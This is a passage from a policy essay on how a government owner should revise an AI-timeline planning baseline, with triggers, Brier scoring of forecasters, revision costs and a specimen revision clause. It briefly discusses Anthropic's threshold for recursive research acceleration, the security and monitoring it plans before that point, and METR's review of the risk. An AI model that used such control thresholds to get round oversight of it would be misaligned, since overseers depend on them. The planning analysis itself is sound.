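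Triggers respond faster but can miss changes. Much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models. Zvi writes that anyone looking only at public models could have argued that capability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. A trigger based on public models might not have gone off.

Progress triggers also don't prompt a revision if progress stops. If the best system's score on the grid control test stays the same for two years, no milestone is passed and nobody has to reconsider a date that now looks too early. An owner also needs a trigger for stagnation, and a calendar review in case something happens that no trigger covers.

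### Have RAND's triggers been reached?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their long-timeline assumptions if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first trigger had probably not happened by late 2026, but it was close. The September horizon was about one working week and, at the recent pace, would double to two around January 2027. In June, the Government Office for Science had already noted early signs of weeks-long tasks. However, the trigger does not specify a success rate, and these horizons are for 50% success.

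The second depends on what "substantially" means. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index that measures how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August and explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

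| Meaning of "substantially automated" | Share of Anthropic's AI research | More than half? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does at least large portions of a task, under close human direction | Over 90% | Yes |
| AI does at least most of a task from a high-level prompt, under supervision | 26% | No |
| AI works with no human involved | None | No |

The middle reading seems the most natural, and under it the trigger had not been met by August. But the share had been under 1% in February, so it could pass half fairly soon. The figures also cover only one company, Anthropic, which built the index from its own work records. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly and give outside evaluators access to its data, which would make the index more useful as a trigger.

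### A disputed threshold

People can argue even about a numerical threshold. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

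METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a comment quoted by Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

METR's estimates are consistent with both views. Its central estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, just short of double, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes a speedup of only about 1.7 times to AI. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's share, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

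Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether somebody has crossed a threshold can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. An owner can reduce this risk by naming a judge for each trigger and keeping the consequence small. If the owner only has to review the figure when a trigger is met, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work, so the judge can count doubtful cases as meeting the trigger.

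Sarma and colleagues also caution against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and reached near-maximum scores on difficult tests without any single milestone changing policy dramatically, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. These are good reasons not to commit in advance to a particular response, but weaker reasons not to commit to a review, since milestones are easy to ignore when nobody has to react to them.

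### Keeping score

Revision should also consider which forecasters have been right, so the owner has to keep every forecast with its date, exact question and probability. Otherwise a forecaster who predicted 2029 in 2026 and 2035 in 2028 could later point to whichever answer looked better.

The standard measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

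Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

It may be years before an AI system passes the grid control test, so the owner would have to score the panel on smaller questions that resolve sooner. The table gives invented forecasts for the end of 2027.

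| Question | Happened? | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Early score | Late score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the best system handle 100 of the 300 emergencies? | Yes | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Will a grid company run a control room overnight with no staff? | No | 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Will the software time horizon pass 1,000 hours? | Yes | 80% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
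| Average | | | | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The early forecaster's score is better, at half the late forecaster's, but three questions are too few to rule out luck. If the late forecaster's probabilities were exactly right and the three questions were unrelated, the early forecaster would still get the better score about a third of the time. With 30 unrelated questions of the same kind, that would happen only about 2% of the time.

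Reweighting after three questions could shift the baseline considerably. If the owner started with equal weights and applied Bayes' rule to these results, the early camp's weight would rise to 60% and the pooled median would fall from 6.7 years to 4.8. This calculation treats the questions as unrelated, although two of them depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. It also assumes that skill at forecasting next year carries over to forecasting the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues point out that it may not, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to experienced forecasters. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

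The AI Futures Project's record shows how early scores can mislead. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project put the pace by August at 70–90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. The November estimate uses a different measure, so the group's forecasts had not simply gone from too early to too late. But a baseline owner who had cut the group's weight in February would have done so shortly before the evidence moved in its favour.

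The measured pace also depends on the scoring method. Averaging the February results by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75% and taking their median gave 84%. The owner should therefore choose the questions, the scoring formula and the rule for changing weights before any results come in. A reasonable rule would keep the weights equal until at least 30 questions had resolved, with no more than a third of them about the general pace of AI. After that, the weights could change, but neither camp's would fall below 20%. In the earlier example, cutting the early camp's weight from 50% to 20% delayed the cautious date by only a year, so a 20% floor protects departments that need to be ready early.

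### What changing the figure costs

A baseline that changes with each new forecast would be hard to plan around. Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. Less than a year later, his group moved its dates back towards 2027. A department that had followed these forecasts would have postponed its contracts and then tried to bring them forward again. Sarma and colleagues warn against starting and stopping research and training programmes in this way, because such programmes take years to produce results.

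The costs used earlier for the reserve of grid controllers suggest how large a change has to be to justify revising the baseline. Suppose that changing the readiness date costs £15 million in cancelled courses and new contracts. Making the reserve ready one year later saves at most £10 million in upkeep, which is less than the change costs. Making it ready one year earlier, before counting the £15 million, saves a net £90 million if the AI is already running that year and wastes £10 million if it is not. The earlier date is therefore worth choosing if the chance that the AI will be running is above 25%. If changing the date cost nothing, the threshold would be 10%.

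An owner can therefore publish new forecasts often but change the planning figure seldom. The owner should always compare each new forecast with the one on which the current figure is based. If the median moves six months earlier every quarter and the owner compares it only with the previous quarter's, each change looks unimportant, but after two years the median is four years earlier.

Frequent revision also attracts lobbying. A company that wants an early date in the baseline can announce an impressive result just before a review, and a finance ministry that wants a late one can ask for another round of consultation. A cut-off date for evidence helps against last-minute announcements, and a deadline for the review helps against delay.

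Leaving the baseline unchanged for too long is also risky. American officials wrote the 15 National Planning Scenarios in the mid-2000s, when the attacks of September 2001 dominated emergency planning. The scenarios were the basis for the terrorism-heavy list of emergency capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues criticise. Only one of the 15 covered a major hurricane when Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people in August 2005. The government did not replace the list of capabilities until 2011.

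Updating the details of each scenario would not have solved this problem, because the mix of scenarios was at fault. An AI baseline could go wrong in the same way if reviewers kept recalculating the date for the grid control test without asking whether the grid was still the right thing to worry about. Every few years, a partly new panel should choose the questions again and derive the figure without seeing the old one.

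### A specimen revision clause

The clause below is for the grid baseline, whose planning figure is 2033. If the owner misses a deadline, the planning year falls back to 2029, roughly the 25% quantile of the pooled forecast, but only for cheap measures that departments can cancel. If the fallback covered all measures, the energy department could get its control rooms early by delaying the review.

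1. **Owner.** The government's chief scientific adviser owns the baseline and publishes the panel's latest forecasts every three months. Ministers adopt the planning figure.
2. **Regular review.** The owner reviews the figure every December, using evidence published by 31 October.
3. **Triggers.** The owner also opens a review if any of these happens:
   - The best AI system handles at least 200 of the 300 emergencies in the regulator's test.
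   - The best score rises by fewer than ten emergencies over three tests in a row.
   - Independent evaluators find that AI does most of the work, from high-level prompts, in more than half of the research at a leading AI company.
   - A government orders a deliberate slowdown of AI development, or ends one.
4. **Judge.** The energy regulator decides within 14 days whether a trigger has occurred. If the evidence is unclear, the review goes ahead.
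5. **Deadline.** Within 60 days of opening a review, the owner recommends a new figure or explains in writing why the old one should stand. Ministers decide within a further 30 days.
6. **Fallback figure.** If either deadline passes, departments plan for 2029 when deciding on measures that cost less than £10 million a year and that they can cancel within a year, such as keeping retired controllers on call. They keep 2033 for everything else until ministers decide.
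7. **Existing contracts.** A department changes a signed contract only if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the change.
8. **Scoring.** The owner keeps every forecast with its date and publishes Brier scores as questions resolve. The two camps keep equal weights until 30 questions have resolved, no more than ten of them about the general pace of AI. Neither camp's weight then falls below 20%.
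9. **Fresh start.** Every third year, a panel with at least half its members new reconsiders the test, the assumptions and the triggers, and derives a figure before seeing the current one.
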